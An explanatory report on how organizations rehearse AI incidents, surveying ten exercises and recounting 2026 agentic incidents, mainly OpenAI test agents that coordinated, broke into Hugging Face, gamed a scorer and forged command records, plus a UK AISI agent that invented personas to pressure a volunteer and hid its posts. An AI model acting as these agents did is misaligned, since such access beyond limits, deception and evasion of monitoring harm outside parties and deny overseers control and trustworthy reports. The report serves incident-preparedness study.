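# Why organizations rehearse familiar AI failures and neglect novel agentic ones

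## What is an AI incident exercise, and which failures count as familiar or novel?

An AI incident exercise is a planned rehearsal of an emergency in which an artificial intelligence system causes harm or comes under attack. Governments, companies and AI laboratories hold these exercises to learn, before a real emergency, who would make each decision and where the written plan would fail. They cannot rehearse every failure, and they may favor problems they already know, such as hacking, poisoned training data and deepfakes, over AI systems that deceive their operators, act on their own or set off failures elsewhere. Whether they do is an empirical question, and answering it first requires some definitions.

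### How an exercise is made

AI incident exercises use the same basic method as exercises for other kinds of incidents. In the United States, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) maintains a common doctrine, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), which towns, companies and federal departments can all use. HSEEP defines an exercise as any event that uses discussion or action to develop, assess or validate plans, procedures and capabilities. An exercise gives people a low-risk setting in which to learn their roles and meet the counterparts they would work with in a real incident.

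Planners set an exercise's objectives before they write its scenario, the story of events presented to participants. Senior leaders first set priorities, drawing on risk assessments, earlier exercises, real incidents and grant conditions. A planning team then turns a priority into a measurable objective. In FEMA's sample objective, the staff of a fictional Central City must issue a public alert about a hazardous-materials spill within 15 minutes of first hearing of it. The team writes the scenario once the objectives are set. FEMA says scenarios should be plausible, realistic and challenging, and tells planners to take the threat from the organization's own risk assessment or a similar document, so there is no obvious way for a failure missing from those documents to be included.

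During the exercise, staff called controllers give the players injects, which are new pieces of information that require a response. In an AI exercise, an inject might be a call from a cloud provider about strange traffic from the organization's account. For exercises that involve real operations, a master list sets out when each inject arrives, who receives it and what that person should do next, and controllers can keep spare injects for players who have stalled. The people who wrote the scenario normally do not play. Evaluators watch and compare the players' actions with what current plans required.

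Afterwards, the evaluators write an after-action report, which records strengths and areas for improvement, and an improvement plan gives each correction an owner and a deadline. The *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is a typical example, with numbered findings from a large exercise about a significant cyber incident. The eighth finding is that established relationships are key to coordination, even in a highly technical and automated field. If the process works, organizations use such findings to change their plans, then test the changed plans in the next exercise.

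Exercises come in several formats:

- In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through their response to a written scenario with the help of a facilitator.
- In a functional exercise, staff do their real command and coordination work in real time, but usually only pretend to move people and equipment.
- A full-scale exercise puts real people and equipment in motion, often from several agencies at once.
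- A war game, which FEMA lists simply as a game, has individuals or teams make decisions under set rules and then live with the consequences, often against an opposing team.

A drill tests a single function, such as shutting down one system. FEMA's *Continuum of Exercises* ranks the formats by the commitment they need, from seminars at the bottom to full-scale exercises at the top. The format limits which failures an organization can rehearse. A drill needs defined procedures and measures people against established standards, so an organization with no procedure for a misbehaving AI agent cannot run a drill for that failure. It can still hold a tabletop exercise, which can reveal the need for a procedure.

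### AI agents

A chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an AI agent takes the action itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. Its examples include ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code.

An agent usually consists of a language model and surrounding software, known as scaffolding, that gives the model tools. Suppose someone asks an agent to find out why a payroll program keeps crashing. The agent opens the files, runs the program, reads the error message, edits the code and runs it again. It may repeat this many times without anyone approving the individual steps. In larger set-ups, several agents share a job, and more software divides the work among them.

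The report's experts regard agents as riskier than other AI systems because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm. Someone still has to act on a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent may act on its own mistakes without anyone there to stop it.

### Familiar failures and agentic ones

A familiar failure fits an existing category of incident, such as a hack, a data leak, a deepfake fraud or a biased output. Institutions often have plans for these. In 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited experts to a workshop on what it called a new class of incidents, with AI systems as both targets and sources of risk. For that workshop, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed dividing incidents by whether AI is the object or the subject. AI is the object when, for example, an attacker steals a model, poisons its training data, or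 hides hostile instructions in text that the system will read (a "prompt injection"). AI is the subject when its misuse or malfunction causes the harm.

That division is close to the one between familiar and novel failures, but not identical. Raunak and Cihon's "subject" category includes both a criminal who uses a model to help make a biological weapon and reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task. The criminal is the sort of human culprit that police and security services have always looked for, whereas reward hacking has no culprit. An agentic failure, in which an AI system able to take actions does harm that nobody told it to do, belongs with reward hacking.

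The same slides included an open question for participants about whether existing guidance was sufficient. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on the workshop's findings, still listed an update of the agency's standard incident-response guidelines as future work.

Agentic failures fit badly into existing plans because of three properties, and an incident may have one of them without the others.

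**Deception** means the system hides or misreports what it does. An agent that fails to repair a program might delete the error log and report success. Models have some ability to behave differently when observed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it became more common during 2025 for models to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations.

A failure is **autonomous** when neither a human attacker nor an instruction causes the harm. For example, a purchasing agent asked only to compare prices might place an order and pay for it.

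**Cascade** means that harm spreads from one system or organization to others that depend on it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the example of many agents automatically competing for resources and draining an energy supply or a financial market before people can intervene.

One incident can have all three. For example, an agent running a company's computing jobs might give itself more access than its operators allowed, write false log entries to hide this, and take up so much shared capacity that a hospital's booking system on the same servers goes down.

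The distinctions matter because different failures need different responses. Gruetzemacher, writing about catastrophic loss of control, separates adversarial cases, in which an AI system works against human control, from accidental ones that arise from the way systems interact. Automatic circuit-breakers like those on stock exchanges suit runaway interactions, which stop when the connection is broken. An adversarial system adapts, so responders need a series of escalating measures and must confirm at each stage that the threat has really gone. A team that has only rehearsed disconnecting runaway systems has had little practice at checking whether its monitoring is accurate.

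### Control incidents and near misses

In October 2026, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, gave autonomy an official definition. The document uses "super intelligence (SI)" where most people would write AI. It defines an SI agent as a system that interacts with an environment, receives information and carries out actions on its own in service of a specified goal. The definition sets no threshold of intelligence.

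An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These measures may define the scope of the task or secure human oversight, and they may be implicit rather than written down. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. A control incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the organization. An "SI control near-miss" is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

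The agencies compare this with the older definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information and systems, and breaches of law or security policy. A system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. An incident can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without being told to. The table applies the definitions to some invented cases.

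| Event | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker corrupts a model's training data | Yes | No |
| An attacker's hidden instructions make an agent leak files | Yes | No, because the leak counts as instructed |
| An agent breaks into an outside server unprompted | Yes | Yes |
| An agent moves a robot arm that its operator had put off limits | Not necessarily | Yes |
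| Trading agents, each within its limits, together drain a market | Not necessarily | No |

Under the agencies' wording, the agent that obeys hidden instructions is the instrument of an ordinary attack, even though it may look alarming and autonomous to the people who have to deal with it. A control incident requires autonomy and the breach of a limit, so the definition also excludes a cascade like the trading agents', in which every agent keeps to its rules. It does not require deception, so an agent that openly logs its own unauthorized payment has still caused a control incident.

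The NSA (2026) announcement of the guidance gives unsanctioned network activity, data exfiltration and system compromise as examples of control incidents. Network-security teams already watch for all three. The guidance itself, which also recommends drills, lists less familiar examples in a footnote, including agents that manipulate physical machinery, contact outside parties or carry out financial transactions without authority. A planner who read only the announcement could reasonably write another cybersecurity scenario with an AI agent as the intruder.

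"Loss of control" is a looser term and usually a graver one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves it for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, found that some definitions include failures that already occur, while others cover only highly advanced systems. It instead proposed a scale of severity and persistence, from "deviation" (some harm or inconvenience) through "bounded" loss of control (great damage that people can still contain) to "strict" loss of control (human extinction). An unauthorized payment would be a control incident and, on Apollo Research's scale, a deviation.

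### What would show a bias in the choice of scenarios

When judging exercises, a failure counts as novel if the institution's plans do not yet cover it, even if it is well known elsewhere. An agent that escapes its test environment could be familiar to an AI laboratory but absent from an electricity company's plans. Similarly, poisoned training data is an old topic in computer security, but a hospital that has just bought its first diagnostic model may have no plan for it.

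Scenario selection bias is a systematic difference between the failures that institutions rehearse and those that could occur. "Bias" is used here in the statistical sense and doesn't imply a motive. Detecting it requires comparing the failures in many exercises with those that have occurred or credibly could. Without that comparison, even ten exercises about stolen data are not evidence of bias.

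Scenario documents and after-action reports, where organizations publish them, supply one side of that comparison, and records of incidents and near misses supply part of the other. Deciding what "credibly could" occur is difficult. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. They asked whether each test measured what it was meant to, covered all of it and would carry over to real use. They rated strategic deception, which had the broadest evidence, "weakly plausible". They rated autonomous replication, a system's ability to copy itself, "speculative" because the two available studies pointed in opposite directions. No property reached "highly plausible".

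These grades describe the quality of the evidence and are not probabilities. They are based on models released up to mid-2025, so they are old by the field's standards. Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties under realistic conditions, so the evidence for those properties may stay weak however serious the danger is.

This makes the bias easy to miss. Evidence is strongest for familiar harms, such as AI-generated media and cyberattacks. If a list of credible failures included only well-documented risks, it would favor familiar failures too, and a comparison against it would show no bias. Apollo Research drew a more inclusive list of 12 concrete scenarios from a review of 130 works, but that list includes events nobody has observed. Uuk and colleagues want regulators to adjust their standards of evidence to the type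 of risk, but also warn them against diverting resources from better-documented risks. Any finding of bias will depend partly on how much evidence the investigator requires before counting a failure as credible, and should state that standard.

Exercises also don't need to cover failures in proportion to how often they occur. A rare failure that would do great damage may deserve more rehearsal than a common one that staff handle every week. A stronger sign of neglect would be the near-absence of a whole class of failure from many organizations' programs. FEMA's doctrine rules out major changes to an exercise's design at or after the final planning meeting, so a fair comparison has to consider what planners could have known when they settled the scenario, which may be months before the exercise.

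## Which AI failures have been exercised so far?

Most publicly described AI exercises rehearse a person or a state using AI to do harm. Of the ten compared in the table below, only one clearly begins with AI agents acting without instructions, and a think tank designed it. Several exercises include another novel failure, harm that spreads from one organization to another, but none clearly includes an AI system that misleads the people in charge of it.

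### CISA's two exercises

The US government held its first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents on June 13, 2024. CISA ran it through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with technology and infrastructure companies. More than 50 experts from government and industry met for four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir took part.

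CISA kept the scenario secret at first and later published it. The story follows a company through an attack with several stages:

1. The company receives an alert about a phishing campaign, in which fraudulent messages trick staff into giving up passwords or opening harmful files.
2. Attention turns to Spam-A-Less, the AI spam filter that should catch such messages.
3. Players learn that someone has poisoned the filter's training data. A filter of this kind learns from examples of spam and legitimate mail, so an attacker who tampers with the examples can teach it to let certain messages through.
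4. An employee falls for a trick and downloads a malicious generative AI model into the company's systems.
5. The players have to brief the company's board.

Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, recommended the scenario and highlighted its AI-powered phishing and malicious download.

In CISA's exercise, a human attacker causes everything that goes wrong, using AI as a tool and a way in. CISA limited the exercise to threats to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and nothing in the scenario would count as a control incident.

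The choice of a spam filter as the AI system narrowed the scenario further. A spam filter only sorts messages, so it has little opportunity to exceed its instructions or hide what it has done. Filters that learn from examples were also an old technology by 2024.

CISA had wanted a broader exercise. Its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* gives the aim as capturing information "beyond conventional cybersecurity incidents". But Clayton Romans, the collaborative's associate director, told Axios that the exercise explored the "threats we are seeing now". Kyle Wilhoit of the security company Palo Alto Networks, who took part, said the group also speculated about how attackers might use AI in future. Participants looked for new methods of attack but seem to have assumed that there would be an attacker.

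The June exercise is at most weak evidence of neglect, because few organizations used AI agents in mid-2024, and neither ChatGPT Agent nor Claude Code was on the market. Romans also said that CISA learned whom to call at each company when something goes wrong with an AI system, and that the companies learned whom to call in government, a benefit that doesn't depend on the scenario.

In September 2024 CISA held a second exercise, about an incident in the financial sector. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure used it to test a draft playbook. CISA lists a scenario document only for the first exercise, so it is unclear who or what caused the incident in the second.

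CISA credits about 150 specialists from the two exercises with shaping the final *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025. The playbook tells companies how to voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and explains what CISA may do with that information. According to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), the playbook is for AI providers, developers and adopters.

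A company whose agent broke into another firm's server could presumably use this channel. It is less clear what the company should do if its agent placed unauthorized orders or lied to its operator about finishing a job, because the playbook is about cybersecurity and neither event necessarily involves a security breach.

### A war game for US lawmakers

AI agents were in wide use by the summer of 2026, so exercises from then are a better test of whether planners neglect them. On July 21 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a war game for members of the House of Representatives committees on homeland security and competition with China. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) describes the game's purpose as examining AI-enabled cyber threats, the resilience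 of infrastructure, and what would follow if China obtained "Mythos-level" AI. Mythos is an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

The scenario is set in the summer of 2027. China holds a huge military exercise that in effect quarantines Taiwan, and US intelligence suspects that Chinese hackers are targeting the ports, railways and airports that American forces would need. The lawmakers played the US government, and an AI agent played Beijing. The organizers trained the agent on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*.

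Each side spread a limited number of tokens across ten "attack surfaces" and won a surface if it had three more tokens there than its opponent. Five surfaces were traditional: ports, maritime awareness, freight rail, airports and roads. The other five represented what CSIS calls the emerging AI layer, namely credential targeting, misinformation, sensor manipulation, logistics optimization and prompt injection.

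The game lasted three moves:

- In the first, the Americans spread their defenses widely and the agent concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for roughly three to five days.
- In the second, the Americans protected the main transport hubs but left commercial services exposed. The agent attacked the ports again and opened new campaigns against logistics software and the IT companies that connect shippers, carriers and terminals.
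- In the third, the agent went after AI-enabled logistics software that nobody had defended. Its targets included training data, model inputs and the steps at which people approve decisions.

Cascading failure was an important part of the game. CSIS describes how congestion at a few terminals can spread to trucking, rail schedules, warehouses and military contracts, and the committee's account also mentions "cascading impacts". The lawmakers had to decide what to protect when damage to one company would soon affect others.

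Every cascade, however, began with a decision in Beijing. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) lists these AI-related attacks: stolen credentials, interference with routing systems, a misinformation campaign and, in the final scenario, a prompt injection. The prompt injection also counts as an attacker's instruction. The organizers used an autonomous agent to run the enemy's campaign, but they did not ask the players to deal with an agent of their own that had stopped following instructions.

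The CSIS account opens with OpenAI's disclosure that same month that models in a cybersecurity test had reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The organizers had probably settled the scenario before they heard the news, so the absence of such an incident from the game means little. Their recommendations are more revealing because they wrote them afterwards. CSIS wants Congress to fund more games in which trained agents imitate China, Russia and Iran, and suggests extending the approach to North Korea and nonstate actors, but it does not suggest a game about an American agent that goes wrong. Some of its technical proposals would still help with such a failure, such as tighter limits on what agents may do, tested ways of rolling back a model, and procedures for continuing work by hand.

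The House Committee on Homeland Security's other recent work on AI has a similar emphasis. The committee lists a demonstration of how Mythos finds software flaws, a hearing on AI and cybersecurity, an investigation into the adoption of Chinese models, and a demonstration of AI with its safeguards removed, which extremists are increasingly using. These subjects all involve hostile people or rival states, which is reasonable for a homeland security committee.

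### European officials and a misused model

Ministers and officials would run the response to an emergency, with lawmakers overseeing it. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises for senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The policy research organization RAND Europe developed them with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet.

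In the crisis, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had publicly backed and funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the first of two turns, the cabinet could at least put pressure on FlowGPT's developer. The second turn introduced a competing open-weight model that was just as capable and had few safety constraints. Anyone could download and run it, so pressure on a single company was now of little use.

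The officials struggled to decide whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem that had grown, and debating this took time they could have spent responding. They had no independent way to judge what the model could do, so they depended on risk assessments from a developer with an interest in reassuring them. Afterwards they asked for thresholds agreed in advance and for their own technical experts.

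Both would also be useful in an agentic failure. But the cabinet only had to doubt the company's account of its model. If a model were deceptive, technical experts would also have to doubt their own test results. The scenario did not raise this harder problem.

The exercises drew on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which discusses both loss of control and malicious use, but the organizers chose scenarios about malicious use by criminals.

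### How AI companies plan for "the day after"

AI companies know more than anyone else about how agents misbehave, so they are well placed to rehearse it. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought it would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected such an event within six to twelve months.

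This planning does include rogue agents. Curi says the crisis might start when a swarm of agents breaks out of a company's internal test environment, or when a criminal finds an unexpected use for a model already on the market. As an example of the second, she describes a recent campaign against South Korean financial organizations, in which a hacker allegedly used AI tools to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers.

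The planning barely distinguishes between the two, probably because it is mainly about politics. The executives include worst-case scenarios, but Curi reports that they focus mainly on educating members of Congress. They believed regulation had no chance of passing at the time, and wanted to influence the laws Washington would turn to after a disaster. They also assumed that Democrats would do well in the midterm elections and then move quickly to shut down AI. For those purposes the cause of the blackout hardly matters, because the public would be angry either way. It would matter a great deal to engineers, who can cut off a criminal's access to a model by closing an account but may have no account to close when the cause is a swarm of escaped agents.

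Curi's report covers executives, and the companies' technical staff may rehearse different things. OpenAI told her that its teams work through "a range of potential scenarios" in preparedness exercises and do not regard these scenarios as inevitable. It did not say what they were. Anthropic declined to comment.

### Exercises that go beyond a human attacker

The clearest counterexample comes from RAND, the American parent of RAND Europe. Its "Day After AGI" exercises concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical and disputed category usually defined as AI that can match people at every intellectual task. In each two-hour exercise, 10 to 16 participants work through a crisis in two turns. They usually play senior members of the US National Security Council and must advise the president on how to respond.

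Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran one of the scenarios four times, as they report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. In it, a massive cyberattack turns out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents that are spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. Nobody knows their motives. This is an agentic failure and also a cascading one, since the agents undermine economies, militaries and society at large.

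RAND's other published scenarios are less of an exception. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants about a virus that people had designed with AI. In the scenario, someone releases the virus by accident, a pandemic follows, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The technology is new, but the participants' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which public health agencies have wanted for years.

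Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* on six exercises they ran in which no AI system fails. In the scenario, US intelligence learns that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and then an American company announces that it has got there first and asks for government support. The participants disagreed about how dangerous this was. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. Participants could worry about AI escaping control, but they didn't have to manage it.

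Other organizations have explored several possible futures at once. In spring 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a full-day exercise with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. This matters for the premise because a department at the center of a national government helped run the exercise. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* explores a range of ways AI might develop and urges governments to start work immediately on the most challenging ones. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI, is also open-ended. Its players act for governments and technology companies, and their choices largely decide what goes wrong.

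### Counting the cases

The table sets the ten cases side by side. "Conceals" refers to deception by an AI system that no attacker has ordered.

| Exercise | Who ran it | Who or what starts the harm | AI conceals anything? | Harm spreads between organizations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI tabletop, June 2024 | CISA | Human attacker | No | Not a focus; follows one company |
| Second AI tabletop, September 2024 | CISA | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
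| AI national security scenarios, spring 2025 | CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office | Several possible futures | Unclear | Unclear |
| Two Moonshots, published 2025 | RAND | No AI failure; a race with China | No | No |
| Robot Insurgency, published 2025 | RAND | AI agents | Unclear; motives unknown | Yes |
| Viral Uplift, published 2026 | RAND | People using AI, and an accident | No | Yes, by infection |
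| FlowGPT, published 2026 | RAND Europe, UK AI Security Institute and Mila | Criminals | No | Many victims, but no clear chain |
| Taiwan war game, July 2026 | CSIS | Chinese state | No | Yes |
| "Day after" planning, reported October 2026 | AI companies | Criminals or AI agents | Unclear | Yes |
| Intelligence Rising, repeated game | Its own facilitators | Depends on the players | Depends on the players | Depends on the players |

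People or states start the harm in four of the ten rows, and AI agents start it in one. Another row, on the companies' planning, allows for either. One row contains no AI failure, and the other three have either an unclear cause or too many possible causes to classify. The ratio of human to AI origins is four to one where the origin is reasonably clear, but the numbers are small, and reclassifying a single row would change it a good deal.

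No row has a clear "yes" for deception. Robot Insurgency comes closest, because its players do not know at first who is attacking them. But an unidentified attacker is a familiar problem in cybersecurity. A deceptive system would create a different problem, because operators would believe an agent was working normally on the basis of what it told them.

Exercises cover cascades much better. Harm spreads between organizations in four rows of the table, although in Viral Uplift it spreads by infection rather than through connected systems. FlowGPT is a borderline case, since criminals who attack a hundred companies with the same model harm each one separately, and the harm need not spread from one victim to the next. Planners may find cascades easier to include because a closed port or a power cut has much the same effects whatever caused it, so existing plans already cover part of the scenario.

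The premise therefore needs narrowing. On this evidence, organizers do rehearse cascading failures, but only those that a person triggers. They have seldom rehearsed autonomous failures, and almost never deception.

### How far the sample can be trusted

These ten cases are not a representative sample. They come mostly from the United States, and three are from a single RAND series. They include no exercises by central banks such as the Bank of England, by election authorities or by Asian governments, all of which might have different priorities. They also leave out the work of the Institute for Security and Technology, another American think tank. A wider search could find more agentic scenarios or just more phishing scenarios.

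The three RAND scenarios were run 20 times in total, including four runs of Robot Insurgency. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total number of games in the hundreds, and RAND's Rich Girven has mentioned at least one more scenario, Cyber Surprise. If many of the other games were about uncontrolled agents, counting runs would give a quite different picture from counting published scenarios.

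Secrecy could distort the public record in either direction. Axios described CISA's initial silence about its scenario as standard practice for tabletop exercises. AI companies may also rehearse an agent's escape more often than the record shows, because disclosing the details would expose weaknesses in their security. But think tanks routinely publish their work, while agencies often don't. If think tanks also choose less familiar scenarios, the unpublished exercises could be more conventional than the ten in the table.

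Who practices also matters. CISA's second exercise tested a draft procedure with companies that would later have to use it. RAND's exercises require no preparation and are meant to discover which capabilities and plans a government would want. RAND initiated Robot Insurgency and paid for it from its own income and philanthropic gifts, so the exercise is not evidence that any agency saw a need for it. Its players concluded that the United States had no plan for responding to such an attack and lacked the means to carry out a plan. Four groups have usefully spent two hours each thinking about the problem, but the engineers and officials who would have to find and shut down the agents may never have practiced doing so.

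## What happened when AI agents failed in practice?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well a large group of AI agents could hack practice software when the agents went on to break into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, a target nobody had given them. Engineers at both companies had to find and stop them. This is the best-documented agentic failure so far. Other cases from the second half of 2026 show deception more clearly, but there is still almost no record of an AI system starting a cascading failure.

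### The Hugging Face break-in

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, to prove the attack worked. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, computing environments that should have isolated the agents from the internet and from one another. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

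*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did between July 7 and July 13. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked.

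Many of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake. On July 8 an agent stuck on one of them began leaving notes in an internal service that supplied software packages. Other agents found the notes and replied. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They gave one another assignments, and some sacrificed their own chance of passing the test to run risky experiments for the group.

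On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face passwords and keys left exposed on the internet. The next day agents used malicious uploads to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and then to run commands there. About 700 agents joined the attack. According to OpenAI's own technical report on the incident, they ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, with some help from the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

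Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time classified about 60 as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' work. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely, and they say the two motives are often hard to tell apart. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's report still describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions.

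If the investigators are right, the agents didn't need the attack even to cheat. They had already worked out how to produce the correct flags, but they had read the paper describing the test and expected the scorer to check how they got each flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had. Someone writing a conventional scenario starts by deciding what the attacker wants, and would be unlikely to come up with an attack the attacker didn't need.

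The agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. At least one decided not to take part because it judged the activity malicious. None tried to tell a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it.

OpenAI limited the investigation by choosing the dates and agreeing on seven questions, and it could remove non-public information from the published version. Commenters on the forum LessWrong, where *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* also appeared, objected that these limits excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They say they cannot rule out that it misled them. The counts of agents and messages come from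 server records and are probably more reliable than the findings about motive.

### How the companies found out

OpenAI had several warnings before it understood what was happening. The dates below come mostly from its technical report.

| Date (2026) | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | An OpenAI security tool flags scanning inside the research network; responders trace it to ExploitGym and find an earlier message board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
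| July 4–6 | Agents' traffic knocks out the package service; responders find that an intruder has administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilds the service, closes the flaw and tells JFrog, the company that makes the software |
| July 7 | Nothing new | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 13 | Hugging Face is dealing with an intruder | Hugging Face cuts off the intruder's access |
| July 16–17 | OpenAI learns of the break-in from Hugging Face's public disclosure | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
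| July 19 | A security tool flags unusual account activity at OpenAI | OpenAI begins to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
| July 21 | | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI's response in early July was competent by the usual standards of computer security. It took the damaged service offline, preserved the evidence, canceled the agents' credentials, repaired the flaw and warned the supplier. Then it restarted the tests with many impossible tasks still in them, without having dealt with the behavior that led agents to find the flaw. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again, and then exploited a different flaw in the same software. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about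 the message board or understand what it meant.

Nine days after the first command ran on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably behind the intrusion. Hugging Face had already ended it without knowing whose agents they were.

The incident also involved several other organizations. JFrog had to repair its software. The agents had taken over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base, so Hugging Face asked Modal to shut them out. The agents had also stored files in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. Hugging Face hired outside forensic experts and reported the attack to law enforcement, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*.

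### Incidents in Britain and Australia

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the hacking abilities of new models on simulated networks. In August it disclosed that some agents in one such test had acted against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure one of the project's volunteers to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

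AISI's security team noticed the problem on July 28, when general monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. The team stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the behavior had started three days earlier, and nobody had been watching the test as it ran. AISI later told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to inform the users the agent had contacted.

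AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not escape from a sandbox. It also had not told them to leave real people alone. Under the definition that US agencies published in October, this would still be a control incident, since the limits that an agent breaches may be implicit. AISI is unsure how far the agent understood that the people were real, though the agent's understanding makes little difference to the volunteer who receives the messages. A player in an exercise would face the same uncertainty.

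In October, Cyber Daily reported that OpenAI had admitted one of its models had accessed non-public Australian government data. This was the second such breach, and the prime minister had already rebuked the company. Whether these were control incidents depends on whether anyone had asked the model to get the data, but either way OpenAI had to answer to a foreign government for something its model had done.

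The other case had trivial effects, but it happened in ordinary use. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, drew attention to an AI assistant whose user had asked only for a gym booking. The assistant changed the gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this.

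Most of the serious evidence comes from laboratories that were testing for dangerous abilities with some safeguards off. OpenAI says its standard instructions for public products cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100 in a later version of the test. These incidents therefore don't show how often a bank's or a hospital's agents would do the same. But METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

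### Deception that set off no alarm

The July incidents involved deception as well as hacking. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had developed ways to make their records show one command while the computer ran another. About 7% of the transcripts contained such forgeries, and as far as the investigators could see, all of them were small, obvious tests. The agents reasoned mostly about fooling the automated scorer and getting past automated security checks, and rarely about fooling people.

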